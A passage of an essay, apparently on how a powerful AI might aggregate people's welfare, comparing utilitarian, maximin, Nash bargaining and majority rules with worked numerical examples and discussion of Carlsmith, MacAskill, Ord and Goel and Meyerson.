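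Even that test would provide little evidence about an AI with far greater powers. In the coffee experiment, the worst outcome for anyone is a cup of their least favourite coffee. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' calculations, every possible model has an exact opposite that makes the reverse choices, so the most a person can lose compared with random choice equals the most they can gain. A powerful AI might be able to harm people far more than it could benefit them. It might also be able to create people, change what they want, or make some of them vastly better than others at turning resources into welfare, none of which the models in these experiments could do. A chatbot can also give each person a different answer, but many decisions that a powerful AI might make would apply to everyone at once.

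## Whether the wrong rule loses potential or destroys what people have

The wrong aggregation rule could be catastrophic in two senses. People could end up much worse off than they are now, or they could keep what they have but get only a tiny fraction of what the AI could have achieved. The argument's third premise, that each rule's optimum is terrible or nearly worthless by the other rules' standards, covers both.

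In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) separates two fears about "Clippy", an imaginary AI that wants to turn the whole universe into paperclips. One is that such an AI would kill people, rob them and overthrow their governments. The other is that its values would shape the future, which would then be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith argues that societies have strong norms against killing and robbery, but much less clear norms about the second problem on its own. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who spend all their own money on making paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, however pointless their hobby seemed.

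### What each rule guarantees

Suppose that an AI can leave everything as it is, that the same people will exist whatever it does, and that it measures their utilities correctly. Whether it follows the utilitarian, maximin or Nash rule, the outcome it selects will then score at least as high under that rule as the status quo.

In the hundred-unit example, where A gains 10 points from each unit and B and C each gain 1, suppose A now has 20 units, B and C have 10 each, and nobody uses the other 60.

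| | A | B | C | Sum | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 200 | 10 | 10 | 220 | 10 |
| Utilitarian | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining from the status quo | 400 | 30 | 30 | 460 | 30 |
| Maximin | 48 | 48 | 48 | 143 | 48 |
| Majority (B and C) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Under the utilitarian rule, total utility can't fall, so the winners always gain at least as much as the losers lose. But any individual may lose everything, and everyone except one person may lose everything at the same time.

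Maximin never reduces the lowest utility, but it may bring anyone else down to that level to raise it slightly. Suppose D, who gains only a hundredth of a point from each unit, joins them again, and everyone starts with 25 units. Maximin would leave all four with just under one point, so D would gain about 0.7 points, while A would lose 249 and B and C would lose 24 each. Most people would call that a disaster, even though the worst-off person gains.

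Under majority rule, a single vote can't harm more people than it helps, but it may take everything from the minority. A cycle of votes can leave everyone worse off.

When the status quo is the disagreement point, Nash bargaining can't make anyone worse off, because it excludes any outcome in which someone falls below that point. The Nash outcome therefore can't have a lower sum or minimum than the status quo, and no majority would vote to reverse it. This means it is never worse than the status quo by the other rules' standards. The utilitarian and maximin rules don't guarantee this; in the table, the utilitarian outcome has a lower minimum than the status quo, and the maximin outcome has a lower sum.

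This protection depends on using the status quo as the disagreement point. If gains are measured from zero instead, the Nash rule gives A 333 points, a heavy loss if A started with 600. The protection also covers only expected utility. A lottery for all 100 units, with a 40% chance for A and 30% each for B and C, scores as highly under the Nash rule as the division in the table but leaves two of the three people with nothing.

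### Can a rule make everyone worse off?

Under the same assumptions, the utilitarian rule, maximin and Nash bargaining from the status quo never select an outcome that is worse for everyone than the status quo. To prove this, let sᵢ be person i's utility in the status quo and uᵢ their utility in some other outcome, and suppose uᵢ < sᵢ for every person.

- Adding up these inequalities gives Σuᵢ < Σsᵢ, so the outcome doesn't have the largest sum.
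- If person k is the worst off now, the lowest utility in the outcome is at most uₖ, which is less than sₖ. The outcome therefore doesn't have the highest minimum.
- Nash bargaining excludes the outcome because someone falls below the disagreement point.

The first two steps work for any feasible alternative, not just the status quo. The Nash rule also never selects an outcome if some alternative is better for everyone, because that alternative would have a larger product of gains. So if everyone now alive would rather go on living, none of the three rules would lead an AI to kill them all, the way Clippy might.

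In a large population, this guarantee is weak, because an outcome in which eight billion people lose everything and one gains isn't worse for everyone. Maximin even allows outcomes in which everyone but the worst-off person loses and nobody gains, since it ranks all outcomes with the same minimum equally. Leximin would rule these out.

The proof also assumes that the same people exist in both outcomes. Suppose the AI could use the 100 units to create new beings who gain 1,000 points from each unit. The largest sum is then 100,000, with nothing left for A, B or C. Their combined utility falls from 220 to zero, even though the sum over everyone who exists rises. Carlsmith makes this point about classical utilitarianism, arguing that a utilitarian with enough power would use the atoms in human bodies for whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

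Maximin can be just as dangerous if it counts only the people who exist at the end. Killing B and C would raise the minimum, because A could then have 1,000 points. Counting the dead as having zero points would prevent this. Nash bargaining protects existing people as long as they are the parties to the bargain and the status quo is the disagreement point, because the AI could then replace them only if that left them no worse off by their own standards.

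Measurement errors weaken all three guarantees. If the AI is never wrong by more than ε about anyone's utility, it might overrate a new outcome by ε and underrate the status quo by ε. Each person can then lose up to 2ε under Nash bargaining, the lowest utility can fall by up to 2ε under maximin, and the sum can fall by up to 2ε per person under the utilitarian rule.

Small errors would therefore do limited harm, but a strong optimizer may find options for which the errors are huge. Suppose an AI measures utility by how satisfied people report being, and discovers a drug that makes everyone report perfect satisfaction while leaving them miserable. The sum, the product of gains and the minimum would all favour the drug. Majority rule would too, if the AI predicted votes from the same reports. Choosing a different rule therefore wouldn't prevent this outcome, even though it would be a catastrophe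 by every rule's standards.

### Measuring the potential of the future

Measuring how much potential an outcome loses requires a scale that runs up to the best feasible future. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) builds one from gambles, much as economists do for a single person's utilities. Extinction has value 0. A best feasible future, which is as good as the future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has value 1. Any other future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and 1 − p of extinction.

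Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it is at least 0.9. They ask how many of the futures humanity might reach would be mostly great if nobody tried seriously to bring about the best one.

The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) compares a "common-sense utopia" with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. In the utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war, environmental destruction or much suffering among animals. The summary concludes that the strong intuition in favour of the utopia is probably wrong, and that even this utopia may fall far short of a mostly great future.

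One of their reasons is that a single flaw may ruin an otherwise excellent future. A society might treat digital minds badly, ban the most valuable experiences, or fill the universe with identical lives when variety matters. In a toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one example, the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

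When a future's score is the product of five factors, the average score is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.64. A future counts as mostly great if it scores at least half of that, and only about 0.6% of futures do.

The model has no negative values, so no future in it can be worse than extinction. It also assumes that getting one thing right doesn't make a society more likely to get the others right. If all five factors were perfectly correlated, the average product would be 1/6, about five times as high as when they are independent, even though each factor's average stayed the same.

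The choice of aggregation rule could be one of these factors, but it isn't necessarily an important one in the model. In the discussion of the summary, Carl Shulman objects that if value depends on very many factors, fixing a few of them still leaves almost all the value lost. MacAskill agrees if there are 100 factors, but not necessarily if there are five. If choosing the right rule raised one factor from 0.1 to 1, the average value would rise by about 0.06 with four other factors, but by practically nothing with 99 others. The wrong rule does the most absolute damage when most other factors go well.

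### Views that treat nearly everything as a loss

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on the toy model, concerns moral views that are linear in resources. On these views, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. According to the essay, a civilization could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

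Even a civilization that used every galaxy could miss most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the value of different uses of resources to have a heavy tail, so that the best use is far better than almost any other. On this view, a mostly great future would have to devote most of its resources to something very close to the best use, and nearly every other future would achieve almost none of the possible value.

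A view with an upper limit on value need not have this result, but it depends on how the view handles bad things. Suppose one star system's worth of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit, and each further one covers half the remaining distance. There are about 10²² stars within reach, and a "bad" star system is as bad as a good one is good. The table gives the value of four futures as a percentage of the best:

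| Future | Linear view | Limit applied to good and bad separately | Limit applied to good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system | almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10²² good star systems | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but one is bad | almost 100% | 50% | almost 100% |
| The same, but a quarter are bad | 50% | 0% | almost 100% |

The linear column assumes that a common-sense utopia is the best use of a star system. If a much better use exists, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, every figure in that column falls.

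The view in the third column is easy to satisfy with good things, but under it one bad star system can remove half the value of the universe. Only the view in the last column accepts a wide range of futures as nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it implausible because it implies that if a million galaxies of happiness were exactly balanced by suffering, adding a single common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great. The view may also favour extinction, because a small risk of an extremely bad future could outweigh a large chance of a good one. The limit makes a practical difference only if it applies to the value that humanity adds. If it applied to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity's contribution would be so small that the view would be nearly linear again.

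The commenter OscarD suggests multiplying people's average welfare by a function that levels off as population grows. This avoids the sudden jump from worthless to mostly great. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar view. He adds that it too would probably favour extinction in the near term, and that it would have to apply only to humanity's own contribution.

These views don't correspond exactly to the aggregation rules. The utilitarian rule is linear if it counts everyone who could ever exist. If it counts only existing people, and there is a limit to how much good resources can do for each of them, it behaves more like a view with an upper limit. Suppose an outcome gives every existing person at least 80% of the most they could ever have, with utilities measured from zero. The sum, the minimum, and the equally distributed equivalent for every value of α in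 between are then each at least 80% of their highest possible values. That outcome can't be nearly worthless under any of these rules if they count only existing people, but it might be to a total utilitarian who counts possible people.

Someone unsure which view is correct has to put the views on a common scale, and the choice of scale again affects the answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal probability to three views that value the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. If all three agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best future, the utopia's average value is about 0.53. But in the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On this scale, that discovery would, oddly, have cut the linear view's weight in everyday decisions to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill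 prefer scales that give the linear view more weight, which makes a loss of potential look larger.

### A small fraction of an enormous best

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a future could be wonderful in absolute terms and still have almost none of the value of the best feasible future. On a linear view, both today's world and the common-sense utopia round to 0% of that value, although the utopia has more than ten times as many people, all very happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish between hoping for a gamble and choosing it. Someone could believe that a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is more valuable than a guaranteed utopia, and still think it wrong to take that risk with other people's lives.

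The loss may be real despite this objection, because if happy lives are good, a universe with far more of them could be far better. But when the loss consists only of happy people who never exist, no existing person is worse off, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is wronged. By contrast, when an AI gives someone one point of utility and could have given them a thousand, that person misses out. Measuring outcomes only as a percentage of the best feasible future doesn't distinguish between these cases.

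People can also hit a small target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for designs that fly. A strong optimizer is very good at hitting targets, so the danger is that someone gives it the wrong one.

### Are other people as alien as a misaligned AI?

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* extends the worry about lost potential to differences between people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human value is fragile. If an AI's goals omitted just one part of it, such as a dislike of boredom, the future might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be happy with such a future. If small differences in values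 ruin everything under extreme optimization, then by Yudkowsky's values these friends are as dangerous as an AI that maximizes paperclips.

The argument extends to nearly everyone. Most people's values are partly conflicting impulses, and two people who tried to make theirs consistent could end up with very different goals. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, so their goals conflict even if they agree about what makes a life good. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and should not even trust themselves after reading a book that slightly changes their minds.

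Carlsmith stops short of this, because he thinks a great many people would do much better than Clippy, by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live. He also thinks much of the fear comes from imagining anyone with unchecked power over the universe. People live together now partly because they share some values and partly because nobody has that much power.

Carlsmith cites an objection from the researcher Katja Grace to the idea that value is fragile. Image generators trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, even though faces could also be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Whether small errors ruin an outcome depends on which errors are likely, and an AI that learns from human judgments might not omit a whole part of what people care about. The comparison is less reassuring about strong optimization, because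 an image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the most extreme one.

Another reply is that people's values would converge if they thought carefully enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. In the discussion of the eutopia summary, MacAskill quotes an argument that if people converged with one another, they would probably converge with AIs and aliens too. If the target is very narrow, a shared human background isn't enough to lead everyone to it. People would need something else, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this would probably persuade other intelligent beings too.

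The argument is weaker against aggregation rules, because Carlsmith imagines one person's values taking complete control, whereas a rule includes everyone's. Suppose two people's utilities across a million options are independent and normally distributed. The first person's favourite option is typically 4.9 standard deviations above average for them but only average for the second person. The option with the largest sum is about 3.4 above average for each, so each gets about 71% of the gain over average that they would get if they chose alone.

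But including everyone may not be enough. With n people, the same calculation gives each person only 1/√n of what they would get as dictator, which is 10% for a hundred people and almost nothing for eight billion. The calculation assumes that one outcome has to serve everyone and that their preferences are unrelated, which is much too pessimistic for human beings. The gains can also be lopsided, as in the hundred-unit example, where the utilitarian outcome gives A everything, just as if A were dictator.

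In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith suggests that decent people give other people's preferences some intrinsic weight and respect boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and property. They don't treat others merely as obstacles to the best use of matter. He doesn't think only preferences should matter, partly because that would mean giving weight to sadists' preferences.

Readers disagreed about whether this conflicts with utilitarianism. Roger Dearnaley commented that most people want to do as they like in their own homes, so a utilitarian who counted everyone's preferences would already value personal freedom. That is true, but adding up preferences protects B's freedom only if nobody else would gain more from taking it away. Another commenter, tailcalled, pointed out that an AI that enforced boundaries would encourage people to call everything they wanted a boundary.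 Steven Byrnes worried that AIs that respect boundaries could lose out to AIs that optimize only for how the future turns out.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The two kinds of loss differ in how reversible they are. When people lose what they already have, the loss is often permanent for them, even if society soon corrects its mistake. If an AI lets someone die because the utilitarian rule favours other people, switching to maximin the next year doesn't bring that person back.

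A society that follows the wrong rule usually loses little of its potential unless the mistake lasts. If it corrected the rule after a century, it would lose only a ten-millionth of a future lasting a billion years.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways humanity could lose potential. The first people to settle space may claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever have, and this could happen within decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth. The first generation with the power to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking them through. People might also redesign their own preferences to be fully content with a mediocre future. Nobody would then complain, whereas people who lose what they already have usually notice and object, if they still can.

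Wei Dai, commenting on *Being nicer than Clippy*, thinks the strongest reason not to share power with AIs that have different values is that the decision may be irreversible. Humanity could always hand over part of the universe later, if careful reflection showed that to be right, but it might never get back what it had given away. Carlsmith replies that the same reasoning would allow a few programmers to give power only to themselves, since they could always share it later. Wei Dai answers that other people would have good reason to distrust such a group and would resist it. Wei Dai adds that the programmers shouldn't trust themselves either, because small groups that try to work out morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck.

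## When abundance, division and mixtures bring the rules together

Choosing the wrong aggregation rule matters only if the rules lead to different outcomes. In the earlier examples they did, partly because people could always use more and one person's gain reduced someone else's share. Many real conflicts are less stark, and greater power could eliminate some of them.

### Wants that can be met in full

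In the hundred-unit example, A gains 10 points from each unit and B and C each gain 1, without limit. If nobody could have more than 40 points, A would need 4 units and B and C would need 40 each, so 84 of the 100 units would satisfy everyone.

This outcome has the largest sum (120), the largest product and the highest minimum. It also wins a majority vote against any outcome that leaves someone short, because whoever is short prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. All four rules therefore agree, and they would still agree if the decision-maker had badly misjudged how A's points compare with B's, because each person gets their maximum on any scale.

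The ceiling helps even when there isn't enough for everyone. With 50 units, the outcomes are:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (the most even of several ties) | 40 | 23 | 23 | 86 |
| Nash bargaining | 40 | 23 | 23 | 86 |
| Maximin | 24 | 24 | 24 | 71 |
| Majority (B and C) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Maximin's price of fairness is now 17%, compared with 86% when there was no ceiling. With a ceiling, extra resources bring the rules' outcomes together instead of leaving the ratios between them unchanged.

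A single person without a ceiling can spoil the agreement. Suppose B and C still can't have more than 40 points, but A can, and there are 10,000 units:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Nash bargaining and leximin | 99,200 | 40 | 40 | 99,280 |

The utilitarian rule still gives A everything, because A gains more points from each unit than B or C would. But satisfying B and C completely would lower the sum by only 0.7%. Wrongly following leximin would therefore be a much smaller mistake than wrongly following the utilitarian rule, which leaves B and C with nothing. This problem arises only because A, who has no ceiling, also gains the most from each unit. If A gained the least, the utilitarian rule would satisfy B and C first.

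### Which wants level off

Most people say they want a limited amount of money. Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, 2022). In 86% of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. But between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence.

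According to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article about the study by the sustainability research centre CUSP, economists responded by citing Richard Easterlin and colleagues' analysis of American data from 1975 to 1991 as evidence that wants are insatiable. The survey can't rule out that possibility, since people who imagine being content with $10 million might want more once they had it.

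Research on happiness has not found a clear ceiling either. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being stopped rising somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same increase in happiness. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), and found the flattening only among the least happy 20% of people.

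Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans with a wide range of incomes to two groups of very wealthy people. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that life satisfaction averaged just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. However, because the scale ends at 7, people's reported satisfaction must eventually level off, even if their welfare does not.

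It is easy to read too much into these results. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that a link between income and happiness doesn't show what would happen to the same people if they became richer. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the joint reanalysis took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier work instead of estimating it. Other studies disagree about whether there is a ceiling. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* finds none, but cites Jebb and colleagues, who found one worldwide in Gallup World Poll data.

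If welfare does rise with the logarithm of resources, abundance brings the utilitarian outcome closer to meeting maximin's standard, but not the reverse. Suppose B and C each get log(1 + x) points from x units, and A gets ten times as many points from the same amount. With 100 units to share, the utilitarian outcome gives the worst-off person 55% of the highest possible minimum. With a million units, it gives 86%. But maximin's price of fairness, the share of the highest possible total that it gives up, stays at about 75%. However much there is to share, maximin gives A no more points than B and C.

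Some wants depend on having more than other people, and economic growth can't satisfy those for everyone. In a study of 30,144 people across 162 Chinese counties, Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, found that both absolute and relative income reduced negative emotion, but only relative income improved positive emotion. *Economic development and emotional well-being* also lists comparison with other people as one explanation for the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite substantial economic growth.

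Suppose B and C can each get up to 40 points, 10 of which come from owning more than the other. However abundant resources become, both can get 30 points but only one can get 40, so a small conflict over the last 10 points will always remain.

Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* argues that very rich people would spend most of their resources on the wants with the most slowly diminishing returns. Someone with even a weak wish to do good might then spend nearly everything on other people. But selfish wants can also grow without limit. Someone might want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or a larger collection of enormous artworks than a rival's. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Abundance may therefore end disputes about food, housing and medicine but not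 about other things.

### Dividing resources between people who want different things

People whose wants can't all be met may still want different things. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a great deal, and both think the world is better as a result. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in people's moral views.

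Even opponents can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it, their donations would largely cancel out, so both would prefer to give the money to Oxfam instead. Websites have tried to organize such deals on a larger scale. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, several helped voters in different states swap votes. Another, Repledge, planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place.

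The same idea could work with galaxies. Forethought imagines that most people would be fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants to produce as much welfare as possible. The first group is like B and C, with their ceiling of 40 points, and the second is like A. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. If there are 20 billion galaxies, the second group gives up only one 20-billionth of what it wants, and the first gives up nothing. If each group's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, the sum, the product and the minimum are all within a billionth of their highest conceivable values.

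This works because the first group's satisfaction levels off as it gets more resources. If every group's satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, there is much less to gain. Suppose a hundred groups each want the whole universe for a different purpose. An equal division gives each group 1% of what it wants, so each would think 99% of the future's potential had been lost.

Forethought describes one way around this, which it calls "hybrid goods". Some people might value only bliss and others mainly wisdom. If the two groups divide the universe, each gets half of what it wants. But if a society of blissful and wise people is 80% as good as the ideal by both standards, they can fill the universe with such societies and get 80% each. Forethought doubts that groups with such open-ended aims could often do this, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific.

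People with similar views may even have the least to gain from trading with each other. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so Annie and Bob would probably each gain less from a deal with the other than from a deal with Claudia. Carlsmith's worry about people with slightly different values is therefore hardest to answer by trade when those values are all open-ended.

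Without gains from trade, a group gets only what its own share of resources allows. Forethought roughly guesses that people with the right altruistic values will be about ten times as common among those whose wants keep growing with resources as among people in general. If one person in a thousand has the right values, they would make up only about 1% of those whose wants keep growing.

The outcome of a bargain also depends on when it happens. If the Nash rule divided future resources now, many people might be content with enough to meet their everyday needs. Once they were rich, those needs would already be met, and they would bargain over wants that more resources could always help satisfy.

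Trade also requires trust. Victoria has to trust Paul to keep to his diet and believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts much easier to enforce, which would help with the first problem. Ord thinks contracts can't solve the second. He also warns that people might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

Threats are a more serious version of that problem. Forethought concludes that if people carry out even a modest number of threats, a mostly great future is likely only on a narrow range of moral views. If society could prevent threats, trade would fall short only on views on which value grows in proportion to resources. Even threats that nobody carries out could do great damage, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

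### A third of the best by every rule

Trade needs people who want different things. Another kind of compromise needs only a feasible set that is convex, so that mixtures of feasible outcomes are feasible, and utilities that never fall below zero. Suppose u, v and w are the best outcomes under the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. Their average is

m = (u + v + w)/3

Because nobody's utility is negative, every person gets at least a third of what they would have had under each of the three outcomes. Now score outcomes by the sum, the geometric mean or the minimum. None of these scores falls when someone's utility rises, and dividing everyone's utility by 3 divides each score by 3. It follows that

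- sum(m) ≥ sum(u)/3
- geometric mean(m) ≥ geometric mean(v)/3
- minimum(m) ≥ minimum(w)/3

so the average achieves at least a third of the best possible score by all three rules. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product and ranks outcomes in the same order. It is the fairer measure here, because if eight billion people each kept a third of their utility, the product would shrink by a factor of 3 multiplied by itself eight billion times.

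In the original hundred-unit example, without a ceiling, the average does considerably better than a third:

| Outcome | A | B and C (each) | Share of largest sum | Share of best geometric mean | Share of highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining | 333 | 33 | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Maximin | 48 | 48 | 14% | 66% | 100% |
| Average of the three | 460 | 27 | 51% | 97% | 57% |

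The guarantee of a third holds for any number of people and any conversion rates. In a large population, one rule's optimum can still be nearly worthless by another rule's standard, as earlier theorems showed, but under these two conditions there is always another outcome that is far from worthless by all three standards. A strong optimizer misses that outcome only because its designers told it to maximize a single rule's score.

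A third may still be disappointing, since it falls short of Moorhouse and MacAskill's standard for a mostly great future, which is half the value of the best. The guarantee also limits only lost potential, so people can still end up worse off than they are now. If A already had 50 units, worth 500 points, the average would leave A 40 points worse off. One could prevent this by considering only outcomes in which nobody loses and applying the same argument to people's gains. The average also doesn't satisfy majority rule, since B and C would vote to replace it with an outcome that gives them 50 points each.

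### One compromise for a whole family of rules

Averaging the optima of ten rules guarantees only a tenth of each rule's best score, and α can take infinitely many values. Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, found a much better method. They consider every concave score that treats people alike, never falls when someone gains, and is zero when everyone has zero. A score is concave if a mixture of two outcomes always scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. The sum, the geometric mean, the minimum, and the equally distributed equivalent for every α all qualify.

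Goel and Meyerson prove that n checks are enough to assess an outcome against infinitely many scores. For each k from 1 to n, the check compares the total utility of the k worst-off people with the highest feasible total for the same k. These are the running totals used for Lorenz dominance. If every total is at least a given fraction of its highest feasible value, such as half, the outcome achieves at least that fraction of the best possible score by every measure in the family.

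We can build a good compromise by averaging a short list of outcomes. The list starts with the maximin outcome, which has the highest total for the k worst-off people when k = 1. We then increase k until the highest feasible average for the k worst-off people has more than doubled, add the outcome that achieves it, and repeat. For every k, some outcome on the list comes within a factor of two of the highest total, so the average of the list does reasonably well for all k.

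Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2009), in *Fair welfare maximization*, state the result as a guaranteed share of the best score:

1 / (2 + 2⌊log₂ I⌋)

Here I is the highest feasible average utility divided by the highest feasible minimum, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the hundred-unit example, I is 333/48, or 7, so the formula guarantees a sixth of the best score. But the best compromise, which gives A 487 points and B and C 26 each, achieves at least 54% of the best score by every measure in the family. No single outcome can guarantee more, although a portfolio of two policies, as described earlier, can reach 70% for every α because people choose between them afterwards.

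Diminishing returns also make compromise easier. Goel and colleagues divide one unit of food between two people. The first gets √x points from an amount x, and the second gets half as many points from the same amount. The utilitarian rule gives the first person 80% of the food, while maximin gives that person 20%. Giving the first person 36% achieves at least 89% of the best possible score by every measure.

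The guarantee shrinks slowly as the feasible set becomes more lopsided. If I is a billion, the guarantee is still a sixtieth. If eight billion people can each get at most one point, I is at most eight billion, because averaging everyone's favourite outcome gives each person at least one eight-billionth of a point. Some outcome therefore achieves at least 1.5% of the best score by every measure. The outcome the Nash rule picks, by contrast, might achieve only about 0.002% of the largest sum. A future with 1.5% of its potential would still be a great loss, but that figure is a worst case across every rule in the family at once.

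### When outcomes can't be divided

These guarantees depend on mixtures being possible. Suppose the only options were the utilitarian outcome (1,000, 0, 0) and the maximin outcome (48, 48, 48). The first would leave the worst-off person with 0 instead of 48, and the second would achieve 14% of the largest sum, with no option in between.

A lottery can replace a mixture if people care about expected utilities. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) studies lotteries over kidney swaps, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors exchange donors. If every possible plan treats the same number of patients, a single lottery can be best by every concave measure of fairness. With swaps of three or more patients, the utilitarian rule can conflict with the others.

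If a hospital can carry out either a three-way kidney swap for patients 1, 2 and 3 or a two-way swap for patients 3 and 4, the utilitarian rule always chooses the three-way swap, so patient 4 never gets a kidney. The Nash rule chooses the three-way swap with probability 2/3, and maximin with probability 1/2. Nash and maximin therefore treat 2.67 and 2.5 patients on average, compared with 3 under the utilitarian rule, so both do fairly well by the utilitarian standard.

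But after the hospital draws lots, somebody still goes without. Hospitals can draw again for later patients, whereas an AI that drew lots for the whole future would draw only once. If the lottery were between two extreme futures, the result would still be one of them.

Ord suggests another remedy for choices that people can't divide. If two people have to work together on one person's project, that person could give money to the other's favourite charity in return. Such payments usually beat a coin toss by both people's standards. They work only if the winner can offer something the loser wants enough.

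### When outcomes can be terrible

The averaging proof also fails if utilities can fall far below zero. Suppose A and B can have either of the following outcomes, or any lottery over them:

| Outcome | A | B | Sum | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Extreme | 1,000,000 | −900,000 | 100,000 | −900,000 |
| Average of the three rules' optima | 333,347 | −299,993 | 33,353 | −299,993 |

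The utilitarian rule chooses the extreme outcome. Maximin and the Nash rule, with a disagreement point of zero, choose the ordinary one. Averaging the three optima gives a one-third chance of the extreme outcome, even though that outcome is terrible for B and the Nash rule excludes it.

No other lottery solves the problem. To keep B's expected utility at zero or above, the chance of the extreme outcome can't exceed about 1 in 90,000, and the expected sum is then only about 31, or 0.03% of the largest possible sum. Every possible compromise in this example is therefore either nearly worthless by the utilitarian standard or gives B an expected utility below zero.

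Adding 900,000 to everyone's utility would make all the numbers positive, and the proof would then apply. But a third of B's best score on the new scale is about 300,000, which is −600,000 on the old one. A guaranteed share of the best score is worth having only if a score of zero is tolerable.

Goel and Meyerson give an example with costs instead of utilities. In a version with round numbers, 5,000 people live in each of two villages a kilometre apart, one person lives 100 kilometres away, and there is money for two clinics. Putting a clinic in each village gives the smallest total distance, 100 kilometres, but the remote person travels all of it. Putting one clinic in a village and the other next to the remote house limits everyone's journey to a kilometre, but raises the total to 5,000. No lottery over where to build the clinics keeps both the total distance and the longest expected journey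 within 30 times their lowest possible values. A small chance of a very good outcome preserves a share of its benefit, but a small chance of a very bad outcome can impose an expected cost that outweighs everything else.

### When people care what others do elsewhere

Dividing the galaxies works only if neither group cares what the other does with its share, and many people would care. Alexander's religious believer would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable even from a great distance, and someone who cares about animals or digital minds would care about them in every galaxy.

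Even mild objections could ruin the deal, because they add up across galaxies. Suppose the first group still gets one point from shaping the Milky Way, but loses a billionth of a point for each other galaxy that the second group uses as it likes. With 20 billion galaxies, the first group loses 20 points and ends up at −19. It stays above zero only if the second group uses fewer than a billion galaxies, about 5% of the total, so no division gives both groups even 5% of what they want.

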